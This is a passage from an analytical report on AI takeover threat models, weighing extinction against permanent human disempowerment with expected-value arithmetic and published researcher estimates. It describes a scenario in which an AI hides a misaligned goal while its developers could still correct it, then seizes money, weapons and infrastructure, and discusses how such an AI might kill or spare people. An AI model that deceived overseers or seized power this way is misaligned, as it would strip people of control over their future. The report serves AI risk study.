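# Extinction or Disempowerment: How Human Survival Under a Misaligned AI Changes the Expected-Value Case for AI Risk

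## What a takeover could do to people, and three ways to value it

An AI takeover is an event in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, against their developers' intentions. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not want it to have. Many AI researchers take the possibility of a takeover seriously. A takeover might not lead to human extinction, though public discussion often treats the two as the same thing. An AI that had already won control could have little reason to kill everyone, and perhaps some reason to keep people alive. If most people survived, how much less would preventing the takeover matter?

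How much human survival changes the case for reducing AI risk depends partly on facts that are hard to predict, such as how many people would die in a takeover and whether the survivors could ever regain power. It depends at least as much on what makes an outcome bad. Survival matters a great deal if the main loss is the lives of people now alive, but it might matter very little if the main loss is humanity's chance to shape the next million years, which humans would lose either way. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, someone with a typical worldview should act much the same whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of people or 90%. We can test that claim with simple arithmetic, but only after deciding which losses to count.

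In late 2026, prominent people are warning of an AI takeover within a few years, but they disagree about what it would do to people. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September. On November 9 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the odds at something like a coin flip if development continues as fast as possible. In September, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) gave a 4% risk of irreversible loss of control within one year. A week after the lecture, he said in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the one-year figure was closer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die if a takeover happened,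 and he told the Toronto audience that it would end human self-determination even if people survived. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their reply to readers, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, explains that the title does not express complete certainty, but they still think it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone.

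This disagreement is easy to miss because people on both sides talk about "doom". Researchers often quote a "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects guesses from 10–20% (the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton) to 99.99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and cautions that some people mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control. Two people with the same number may therefore expect different outcomes. The confusion also hinders debate because, as the online essay *Levels of Doom* points out, a person who expects humans to survive without power may dismiss an argument about extinction, even when much of it would also apply to the loss of power.

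### One takeover, three endings

In one possible scenario, a company uses an AI system to run its research and then most of its business, and sells copies to banks, governments and armies. The system is far better than any human at planning, persuasion and engineering. Training has left it with a goal that nobody intended. Its developers would correct the goal if they noticed it, so the system behaves well for as long as they could still correct it. By the time it stops behaving well, it controls money, computers, factories, weapons and many human helpers whom it pays or deceives. In his lecture, Christiano said that an ordinary person or a president who tried to stop such systems would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

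A misaligned AI could take over without killing anyone. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that such a system could gain power largely by peaceful means, such as selling goods and services that people want. He also lists violent means, including biological weapons and attacks on food, water and air. The outcome for people could therefore vary widely.

- **Everyone dies.** Perhaps the AI releases an engineered disease because humans might still interfere with its plans. Or it has nothing against humans and simply builds so much industry that crops no longer grow.
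- **Half of all people die.** War and the breakdown of food and power supplies kill about four billion people while the AI is taking control. Once it has control it has no reason to go on fighting, and the survivors live in a world that it runs.
- **Nearly everyone lives, without power.** Shops stay open and hospitals may work better than before. Parliaments may even go on meeting. Nothing they decide has any effect on what the AI does with the Earth's industry, or with the rest of the solar system.

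The first of these is human extinction, meaning that every human is dead. The other two are forms of disempowerment, in which humans are alive but have lost control over their collective future. Disempowerment is permanent when they cannot regain that control. All three are compared with human control, in which no takeover happens and humans keep power. Human control could still go badly, for example if people fight a nuclear war or end up under a dictator.

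*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do things they would not otherwise do. Incapacitation means that people lose everyday abilities, such as getting food and shelter, forming relationships or building a good life. Disenfranchisement means that humans as a species no longer influence the decisions that shape civilization. Disempowerment as defined above is closest to disenfranchisement. In the story's ending where nearly everyone lives, people could be wholly disenfranchised and still have good jobs, friends and medical care. Bales adds that disenfranchisement makes later extinction more likely, because people who care whether humanity continues now make many of the important decisions, and a takeover would end that.

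Some survivors might live only because the AI had no reason to harm them or still needed their labor. Preservation is narrower than survival because it requires an AI in power to deliberately keep some or all humans alive. Even then, a great deal depends on how much it gives them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that an AI that chose to keep humanity around could, in principle, do so about as well as the resources it set aside would allow. But if it set aside little, that would strictly limit what people could ever become, however comfortable they were.

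### Why extinction and existential catastrophe are different things

Philosophers who write about the worst possible outcomes usually speak of existential catastrophe, which includes more than extinction. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers outcomes that annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Carlsmith follows a later version by the philosopher Toby Ord and thinks of an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilization could realistically take. In this report, existential catastrophe means either extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future.

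Under that definition, a takeover that kills nobody can still be an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes a superintelligent AI that creates a future of almost no value but conserves *Homo sapiens*, as humans have conserved giant pandas. Pandas survive, and some are well looked after, but they have no say in what happens to the planet.

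Extinction can also happen without an existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of humans slowly evolving into a different species whose members live good lives. *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing terrible would have happened. She extends the point to AI. If AI systems replaced humans, and either had good lives themselves or created large numbers of other beings who did, that need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Many readers will resist this, perhaps partly because it is unsettled what "humanity" is. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what people take the word to mean often determines whether they think we ought to prevent its extinction. This is a reason to distinguish the fact that all humans are dead from the judgment that something of great value is lost.

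Carlsmith's argument for worrying about AI similarly separates fact from judgment. The fifth of its six premises is that AI systems' pursuit of power will permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. A reader can accept the fifth and doubt the sixth, for instance because they are optimistic about what the AI would do with the world. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical study of arguments like Carlsmith's, draws on Bales to argue that many senses of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

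Nobody living through a takeover could be sure whether it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses AI to take over the world and seems certain to last. If the term requires that the value really is lost, then a small chance that the regime collapses in fifty years is an equally small chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves still thinks such a definition is reasonable. She worries instead that, under this definition, helping a stranger across the road would be an existential catastrophe if it happened to lead, through events nobody could predict, to a permanent totalitarian takeover a century later. She suggests it may be more natural to define the term by a loss of expected value, which takes probabilities into account.

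### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the average value of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. To find it, one multiplies the value of each outcome by the chance that it happens and adds up the results:

expected value = (probability of A × value of A) + (probability of B × value of B) + …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that eight billion people are alive, the chance of a takeover is 10%, and only deaths count. If a takeover is certain to kill everyone, the expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 8 billion, or 800 million. Suppose instead that the three endings are equally likely after a takeover, and that they involve eight billion deaths, four billion deaths and roughly none. The average is then four billion deaths per takeover, and the expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 4 billion, or 400 million.

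These figures are useful for comparing choices, not for forecasting deaths. No possible outcome in the example has 400 million deaths. A policy that lowers the chance of takeover from 10% to 9% prevents 80 million expected deaths if takeover always means extinction, and 40 million if the three endings are equally likely. Compared with a policy that costs the same and is certain to save 60 million lives, it is better in the first case and worse in the second. The chance of survival can therefore change what someone ought to do, at least if they count only deaths.

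But it is odd to count only deaths. In this example, the count ignores whatever happens to the billions of people who live on without power, and it leaves out everyone who would have been born later. What to count as value is a moral question, and three families of moral views differ on it.

### Three families of moral view

On a **person-affecting view**, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for particular people, usually those who exist now or who will exist whatever anyone decides. The value of a takeover then depends on the years of life lost by the people it kills and on how much better or worse life becomes for the survivors, including any harm from losing power. People who would have been born if humanity had continued do not count as victims, since nobody is there to be worse off. Whether everyone dies or nearly everyone lives matters a great deal on this view, because about eight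 billion lives are at stake, while what the AI does with distant galaxies ten thousand years later hardly matters.

Someone who holds a **total view** thinks an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, no matter who has it or when they live. This counts everyone who will ever exist, and might include AI systems if they can have well-being. Because the future could be very long and its population very large, people who hold this view often arrive at longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most in our most important choices. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that many other moral views also lead to longtermism. On the total view, billions of deaths still count in full, but they are small compared with everything that happens afterwards. Comparing the three endings therefore requires asking what the next million or billion years would contain in each, and how that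 compares with the future under human control.

A **suffering-focused view** puts preventing suffering, especially severe suffering, ahead of creating happiness. It judges each ending mainly by the amount and intensity of suffering, and the strongest versions give happiness no weight at all. The sufferers could be humans, animals or perhaps artificial minds. Greaves notes that people who give suffering very strong priority are less likely to conclude that early extinction would be bad. For them, the ranking of the three endings is not obvious in advance. Extinction would end human suffering, while survivors under AI rule might live well or might live terribly for a very long time. People with this view most fear s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and some of those can happen only if humans or other beings who can suffer stay alive.

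## Setting up the calculation

Once someone has settled on a moral view, working out how much it matters to prevent a takeover takes four steps.

1. List the ways a takeover could turn out.
2. Give each outcome a probability, on the assumption that a takeover has happened.
3. Give each outcome a value on the chosen moral view.
4. Average the values, weighting each by its probability, and subtract that average from the value of the future under human control.

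This calculation gives the stakes of a takeover. It does not yet include the chance of a takeover, so two people who put that chance at 1% and 50% can agree about the stakes. Someone who is unsure which moral view is right has to repeat the steps for each view before trying to combine the results.

The shortest useful list has two outcomes: everyone dies, or at least some people survive under AI rule. Let H be the value of the future under human control, X its value if everyone dies, and D its average value if people survive under AI rule. Let e be the chance of extinction given a takeover. Then:

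stakes = H − [eX + (1 − e)D]

Suppose that H is 100, X is 0, D is 50 and e is 25%. The first three numbers are invented. The 25% is a guess from Redwood Research, though Yudkowsky and Soares would put it far higher. The average value of the future after a takeover is then (0.25 × 0) + (0.75 × 50), or 37.5, so the stakes are 100 − 37.5, or 62.5.

X covers the whole future after a takeover that kills everyone, including whatever the AI goes on to do. It need not be zero. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) points out that, from many perspectives, a future run by misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. Both X and D also have to describe the kind of AI that would seize power, which may be very different from today's chatbots. *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, an online essay, argues that a takeover would mainly be evidence that developers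 had failed to make AI accept correction, and weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

If p is the chance of a takeover, the expected value of the future is H − (p × stakes). Lowering p therefore raises the expected value by the reduction in p times the stakes. With the numbers above, a policy that cuts the chance of takeover from 10% to 9% adds 0.01 × 62.5, or 0.625.

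This assumes that the policy changes only p. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* warns that an intervention's value need not be proportional to how much it raises our chance of survival, because the intervention might also change how good the future is if we survive. *Beyond Existential Risk* accounts for this by splitting the value of an action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value of a future without one. The second is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after the action, multiplied by how much the action changes the value of that future.

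The paper's example is a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable by reducing cultural diversity and making society more authoritarian. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the government, its expected value is 0.99 × 100, or 99. With the government it is 95, so the policy does more harm than good.

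### The survival share

If a takeover were certain to kill everyone, the stakes would be H − X. To find out how much the possibility of survival changes the case for prevention, we can compare the actual stakes with that figure. It helps to define the survival share, s, as the fraction of the gap between extinction and human control that closes when humans survive under AI rule:

s = (D − X) / (H − X)

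An s of 0 means that survival under AI rule is as bad as extinction, an s of 1 means that it is as good as human control, and a negative s means that it is worse than extinction.

The definition of s implies that D = X + s(H − X). If we put this into the formula for the stakes, the average value after a takeover becomes X + (1 − e)s(H − X). Subtracting that from H leaves (H − X) × [1 − (1 − e)s]. Dividing by H − X, the stakes when everyone dies, gives:

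ratio = 1 − (1 − e)s

The table shows this ratio for four survival shares, first using Redwood Research's 25% chance of extinction, then using one much lower and one much higher chance.

| Survival share (s) | e = 25% | e = 10% | e = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no better than extinction) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 (halfway to human control) | 0.625 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 (as good as human control) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
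| −1 (worse than extinction) | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.10 |

The probability that humans survive an AI takeover affects the value of preventing one only as far as a moral view gives survival weight. With a survival share of 0, prevention is worth the same whatever the odds of survival, so the ratio is 1. With a share of 1, prevention is worth nine times as much at e = 90% as at e = 10%. With a share of −1, prevention is worth more when survival is more likely.

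Redwood Research claims that the odds of extinction should hardly affect what someone with a typical worldview does. With a survival share of 0.05, its own figures of 10% and 90% for extinction give ratios of 0.955 and 0.995, a difference that would change hardly any decisions. The claim is right for people with a share that small, but badly wrong for people with a share near 1.

The same formula works with more than two outcomes if D is the average over all the outcomes in which people survive. In the earlier example of three equally likely endings, counting only deaths, H is 8, X is 0 and D is 6 (the average of 4 and 8), measured in billions of people left alive. The survival share is 0.75 and e is one third, so the ratio is 1 − (2/3 × 0.75), or 0.5. This matches the earlier result that allowing for survival halved the expected deaths.

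The choice of zero point and units makes no difference. Forethought explains that the values in an expected-value calculation stay equivalent if we multiply them all by the same positive number or add the same amount to each. For example, if X, D and H are 0, 50 and 100, doubling them and subtracting 300 gives −300, −200 and −100, and the survival share is still 0.5.

The ratio leaves out how large the stakes are. Two people who both put the survival share at 0.5 get the same ratio, even if one thinks H − X is worth eight billion lives and the other thinks it is worth trillions. To compare preventing a takeover with some other good cause, they also need H − X.

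Greaves uses a similar measure to define existential catastrophe. She compares the loss of expected value with the loss from immediate, painless human extinction, and suggests that either 50% or 90% of the extinction loss could be a reasonable threshold. A takeover with a ratio of 0.625 would count as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold but not at the 90% one. This comparison is approximate, partly because her starting expected value already allows for some chance of a takeover.

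### When the ratio breaks down

The ratio makes sense only if human control is better than extinction. The formula for s divides by zero if H equals X, and the ratio has the wrong sign if H is lower than X.

For someone who counts only suffering, X might be 0 because nobody is left to suffer, H might be −10, and D might be −30 because AI rule would be crueler. With e at 25%, the average after a takeover is −22.5, and the stakes are −10 − (−22.5), or 12.5, so preventing the takeover is worthwhile. But the survival share is −30 / −10, or 3, and the ratio is −1.25, which wrongly suggests that prevention would do harm.

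The ratio is also unreliable when human control is only slightly better than extinction. In the same example, if H is 1, the stakes and the ratio are both 23.5. If H is 0.1, the stakes fall slightly, to 22.6, but the ratio jumps to 226 simply because we are dividing by a much smaller number.

In all of these cases it is better to compare the stakes themselves, H − [eX + (1 − e)D], with some other loss that the same moral view takes seriously. Greaves reaches a similar conclusion about her own definition, which uses extinction as a benchmark and therefore picks out terrible events only if extinction is terrible. She thinks the right replacement probably depends on why extinction is not so bad. For someone who welcomes extinction because humans harm animals, she suggests a benchmark based only on the value of human lives.

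A negative ratio can be correct. If H is above X but the average future after a takeover is better than H, then on that view preventing the takeover would make things worse, so the ratio is negative.

### Comparing with a realistic human future

We can easily set H too high if we imagine what humans could achieve if everything went well. The usual definition of existential catastrophe may encourage this because it refers to humanity's potential. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) observe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach. Their own definition, like the one Greaves suggests, uses expected value, which accounts for how likely a good future was in the first place.

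Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* supposes that we have an 80% chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future this century, and that if we do, the future will be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly get. Removing the 20% risk would then gain 2% of the value of the best future. Someone who assumed that every surviving civilization reaches the best future would think it gained 20%, ten times as much.

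Setting H too high also makes survival look less important than it is. Suppose X is 0 and D is 5 on a scale where the best feasible future is 100. If H is 100, the survival share is 0.05, the ratio is about 0.96 and the stakes are 96.25. If H is 10, the survival share is 0.5, the ratio is 0.625 and the stakes are 6.25. The AI and its treatment of humans are the same in both cases, but with the lower H the stakes are about one-fifteenth as large and survival matters ten times as much relative to human control.

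A realistic H also has to allow for later disasters. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticizes estimates that treat the future as safe once we have dealt with one threat. He considers a model in which ten billion people live on Earth for a million years unless a catastrophe causes extinction first. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, humanity lasts about four more centuries on average in this model, instead of ten thousand. The reduction is much smaller if the risk soon falls to a permanently low level, as some longtermists expect, so people who disagree about that will also disagree about H.

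A decision should depend on how good the future would be in the worlds where our efforts made the difference, and these may not be typical worlds. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) makes this point with the example of nuclear war. If we do not know whether humans are naturally peaceful or violent, an effort that prevents nuclear war mostly saves worlds where humans are violent, whereas deflecting an asteroid saves average worlds.

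Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. If it is well run, the future is worth 19% of the best future and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. If it is badly run, the future is worth 1% and the risk is 38%. The expected value of the future is therefore 10%. But if we learn that we have just averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that we live in the badly run world, and the expected value falls to 1.9%. Forethought acknowledges that the effect could go the other way. For instance, if computers can do far more with the same hardware than we now think, takeover is more likely but a good future is also worth more.

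D may need the same adjustment as H. In the comments on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, one reader says we should compare the average world under human control with the average world under AI control. Another replies that we should compare worlds where we only just succeeded in aligning AI with worlds where we only just failed, and that an AI we only just failed to align is more likely to have kept some human values. If so, D is higher than it first seems, and the stakes are lower.

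### Survival and the AI's values are connected

Another common mistake is to multiply separate estimates of the chance of survival and the quality of life after a takeover, as if the two were unrelated. An AI that spares people is more likely to care about them at least a little.

Suppose H is 100, X is 0, and half of possible takeovers involve an AI that cares somewhat about humans. This AI always spares them and leaves them a future worth 80. The other half involve an indifferent AI, which spares humans half the time and leaves survivors a future worth 20. People survive in 75% of takeovers, and the average AI would give survivors a future worth 50. Multiplying 75% by 50 gives 37.5, and so a ratio of 0.625.

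That answer is wrong because two thirds of the takeovers with survivors involve the caring AI. The correct average is (0.5 × 80) + (0.25 × 20), or 45, which makes D 60 rather than 50 and the ratio 0.55. Thorstad finds the same kind of error in a well-known estimate of the value of preventing pandemics, which multiplies separate guesses about the number of future biological catastrophes and the number of future lives at stake. He argues that the two have to be modeled together because a riskier future has fewer expected lives in it.

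The mistake also affects how we judge plans to help people survive a takeover. Suppose shelters raised the chance of surviving the indifferent AI from 50% to 70%, so that people survived in 85% of takeovers instead of 75%. All the extra survivors would live under the indifferent AI, so the gain is 0.10 × 20, or 2. Using a D of 60 would wrongly put the gain at 0.10 × 60, or 6.

The connection between survival and good values could also be weaker than in this example, or reversed. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI might keep a version of humanity edited to suit its own tastes. If most AIs that kept humans alive did this, separate estimates would make D too high instead of too low.

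## How likely people are to survive a takeover

The formula needs a value for e, the chance that a takeover ends in human extinction. No AI takeover has happened, so every published estimate is a judgment. A few people have explained their estimates in enough detail to show which beliefs about AI raise or lower e.

The 25% used above comes from the most detailed estimate, which Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, published in September 2025. He guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average and cause extinction about a quarter of the time. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

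These numbers depend on Greenblatt's definitions. He counts a takeover as causing extinction if it leads to the death of every human within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI rewires their minds against their will until they are effectively someone else, or copies their brains into a computer when they would object even after thinking it over. Someone who freely chooses to become a computer copy (an "upload") counts as alive. He leaves out cases in which AI systems gain power by trading with humans and mostly keep their side of the deal, so his figures exclude some of the gentlest ways AI could take power.

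### Three causes of death

Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's figure for extinction. An AI in full control might build so much industry that it boils the oceans, or might take the biosphere apart for energy and materials. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep people alive. He therefore asks how likely the AI is to have at least a small reason, and how likely that reason is to be enough.

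He gives about an 85% chance that the AI has a small motivation to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motivation would fail to protect them. The chance that it exists and protects people is therefore 0.85 × 0.80, or roughly 70%. He then adjusts for a 30% chance that the AI cares much more, enough to give up over a thousandth of its resources, and for the possibility that it does not want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

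A small motivation to keep humans alive could fail to save them. An impatient AI might see even a month's delay as a serious loss. AIs racing each other might each refuse to slow down for fear of falling behind. An AI might also never act on a goal that matters so little to it, just as companies and governments rarely do a good job on tiny goals unrelated to their main work.

People could also die in the takeover itself, because killing them helps the AI win or keep control. If industrial expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt guesses that the takeover kills about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. He thinks weaker AIs would be more likely to kill many people, since a very powerful one could be sure of winning without doing so. He takes some comfort from human coups, which usually kill few people because plotters often do best by avoiding bloodshed.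 Readers replied that an AI, unlike coup leaders, would not want a population to rule. Another reader worried that an AI might start a nuclear war as the quickest route to power. Greenblatt thinks a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

Killing everyone is much harder than killing billions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees. A process that destroyed global institutions would still need another way to kill all the survivors.

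Finally, an AI might want to kill people, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in AI training, so training could give an AI a strange preference about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the state of the humans now alive.

| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
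|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction die (includes the 15%) |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if industrial expansion does not cause extinction | about 25% of people die on average |
| Motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

If the three causes are independent, the chance that humanity escapes all of them is 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or about 78%. The chance of extinction is then about 22%, close to Greenblatt's rounded 25%. He expects 35% of people to die on average in the other 75% of takeovers, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35), or about 51%.

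In 2023 Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill over 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone if it did, which makes e about one third. He later cut the 50% to 20%. He became a little more pessimistic again after debating his 2025 notes with readers on the online forum LessWrong, where he gave a 35% chance that industrial expansion kills most people and a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction. If the 25% covers industrial expansion alone, the same multiplication gives an e of about 32%.

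### The claim that sparing people is cheap

Greenblatt's optimism that people would survive industrial expansion depends on his claim that keeping them alive would take a tiny share of the AI's resources. Nearly all the resources an AI could ever use are in space. It could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build shelters, then pause any lethal damage to the environment while it moved people in. Greenblatt thinks this would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. During a delay, some distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands, but he estimates the loss at well under one billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping the Earth livable would take more, though probably still under a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

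Other estimates are similarly small. Christiano, replying to Nate Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. He observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on protecting nature, helping aliens or respecting gods whose existence they doubt. If the gain is that small, even a very faint preference about whether humans live could matter more to the AI.

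Even if keeping humans alive would take an AI few resources, the survivors might not live comfortably. An AI with only a weak preference for human survival might still boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter.

The main objection is that an agent can care slightly about something and still give it none of its resources. One reader of Greenblatt's notes gave the example of a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. She buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her fruit budget on apples. Even if an AI had to give up only a billionth of the reachable galaxies to save the Earth, that could be an entire galaxy with a hundred billion stars, and an AI that slightly prefers living humans to dead ones may much prefer the galaxy. For its slight preference to save humans, the AI would also need another trait, such as a taste for variety or a declining interest in each extra galaxy.

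Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI would give up a billionth of whatever it has, even after learning that it is extremely rich. He thinks this is a natural way to care, and points out that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He concedes that an AI that cares only about the final arrangement of matter would not spare anyone. His critic thought the kind of caring Greenblatt described was a good fit for humans and for minds made up of many competing parts, but a bad fit for AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error to score highly on some measure.

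Sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources that it would not be forced to kill them for their atoms, but how likely it is to want the right thing in the right way remains open. Greenblatt later put the chance that an AI intrinsically cares enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on human survival at about 35%. Much of his remaining optimism comes from arguments that the AI might trade with distant agents who reward it for sparing people, and that it might be in a simulation. Another reader put the chance that an AI would care even a little at 10–15%, counting trade. Combined with Greenblatt's view that an indifferent AI's industry would kill everyone, that estimate would put e at 85% or more.

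An AI could also spare people because they are useful to it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a vast difference in power are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. The paper starts with humans who can still punish an AI, then considers progressively weaker positions. In one case, the AI is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what humans produce. In the bleakest, it has no long-term stake in humanity. Soares thinks usefulness would not protect people for long, because an AI that can rearrange matter well enough could turn humans into better trading partners. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car and which survive today because some people like them.

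### The case for near-certain death

Soares argues that an AI with no interest in people would kill them for two reasons. The first is that it could use the energy in the biosphere as well as the Sun's, and the Earth would freeze if it enclosed the Sun to collect its power. The second is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them would be easier than watching them forever.

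Christiano thinks both reasons are weak for a very powerful AI. He argues that the extra energy is tiny compared with what the AI would lose by delay, and that even a moderately advanced civilization could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Soares agrees that indifference needs a separate argument. He thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

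On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI picks up billions of preferences in training, including one for free people getting what they want, and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. That preference would interact with all the others and could mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count as people and build a paradise for nematodes.

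People survive in some of these futures, so the examples are relevant to D, the value of survival under AI rule, as well as to e. The two camps use the word "death" differently. Soares told Christiano that he does not count an AI's optimized imitation of humanity as survival, and that he was not confidently ruling out a small future for humans on a converted asteroid or in an alien zoo. Moving such an outcome from "survival" to "extinction" raises e, but if we give it the same value under either label, the average value after a takeover and the stakes of a takeover stay the same.

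### Other estimates

In 2023, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. He thought the most likely reason for humanity to die was war between AI systems. A few days' delay would matter little to AI civilization as a whole, but it could make one side lose the war, so each side might seize resources that people need to live. Next he listed weak AIs that threaten or kill people to win control, and AIs with some other preference that conflicts with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data center. He considered complete indifference to human survival a less likely cause than any of these.

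Soares does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. This could lower e, since an AI far ahead of everyone else can leave people alive without losing its lead, whereas several evenly matched AIs might not be able to. One of Greenblatt's readers objected that bloodless takeovers look plausible only if one AI pulls ahead very fast, which Greenblatt thinks unlikely. Greenblatt answered that AIs could also gain control gradually, and that killing many people in the process would only provoke a stronger response.

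The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. In the comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), he put the chance that the human species continues past 2100 if AI disempowers humanity at perhaps 80% or more. He estimated that civilization now uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that a tiny fraction of that would sustain the species. Only a few AIs would need to care about keeping humans alive, and they might do so out of nostalgia, to keep promises to human allies, or to study people.

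This suggests an e of 20% or less, but MacAskill's question differs from Greenblatt's. Disempowerment includes gentle transitions that Greenblatt would not call takeovers, and MacAskill thinks people would feel fine about most cases of disempowerment. His cutoff is also much earlier than 300 years after the event. His figure is compatible with a very large number of deaths, because the species would continue even if only a few thousand people survived.

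At the other end, Levin replies to Greenblatt in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that a takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation. He starts from probabilities that don't assume a takeover, giving 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, 8% to a superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing under 1%.

These figures put expected deaths given takeover at 89% if we leave out the whole 63% and assume that half of people die on average in the 8% group, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 0.89. But the 63% would include any bloodless takeovers. If those made up 10 of the 63 points, expected deaths given takeover would drop to 33 / 47, or 70%. On Levin's figures, e is at most 29 / 37, or 78%, because the 29% includes cases in which a few people survive.

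### One average can describe very different takeovers

Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity on average. If every takeover killed exactly half, e would be 0. If half of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, e would be 50%. Expected deaths are four billion in both cases. The expected share of people killed therefore sets only an upper limit on e.

This difference matters to someone who cares mainly about whether any humans are left. If they put the survival share at 0.5, the ratio from the previous section is 0.5 when every takeover kills half of humanity, but 0.75 when half of takeovers kill everyone. For someone who counts only deaths, the ratio is 0.5 in both cases.

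Levin thinks very low or very high death tolls are much more likely than ones in between. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose or have to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids tend to hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise suddenly. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but mild enough to spare the rest.

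Another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, who posts as Linch, also finds a death rate near 35% implausible, and expects either under 5% or over 95% of people to die even in very violent takeovers. This view is compatible with Greenblatt's 35%, which is an average over all takeovers that stop short of extinction. If a third of them killed nearly everyone and the others killed almost nobody, the average would be about the same. The distinction matters for planning, because food stores that would save many lives in a takeover that killed half of humanity might save few on average if such takeovers are very rare.

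### Why surveys cannot supply e

The best-known expert survey combined extinction and disempowerment in a single question, so it does not give a separate estimate of survival. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the researchers asked four versions of similar questions, of which three had a median of 5% and one had 10%.

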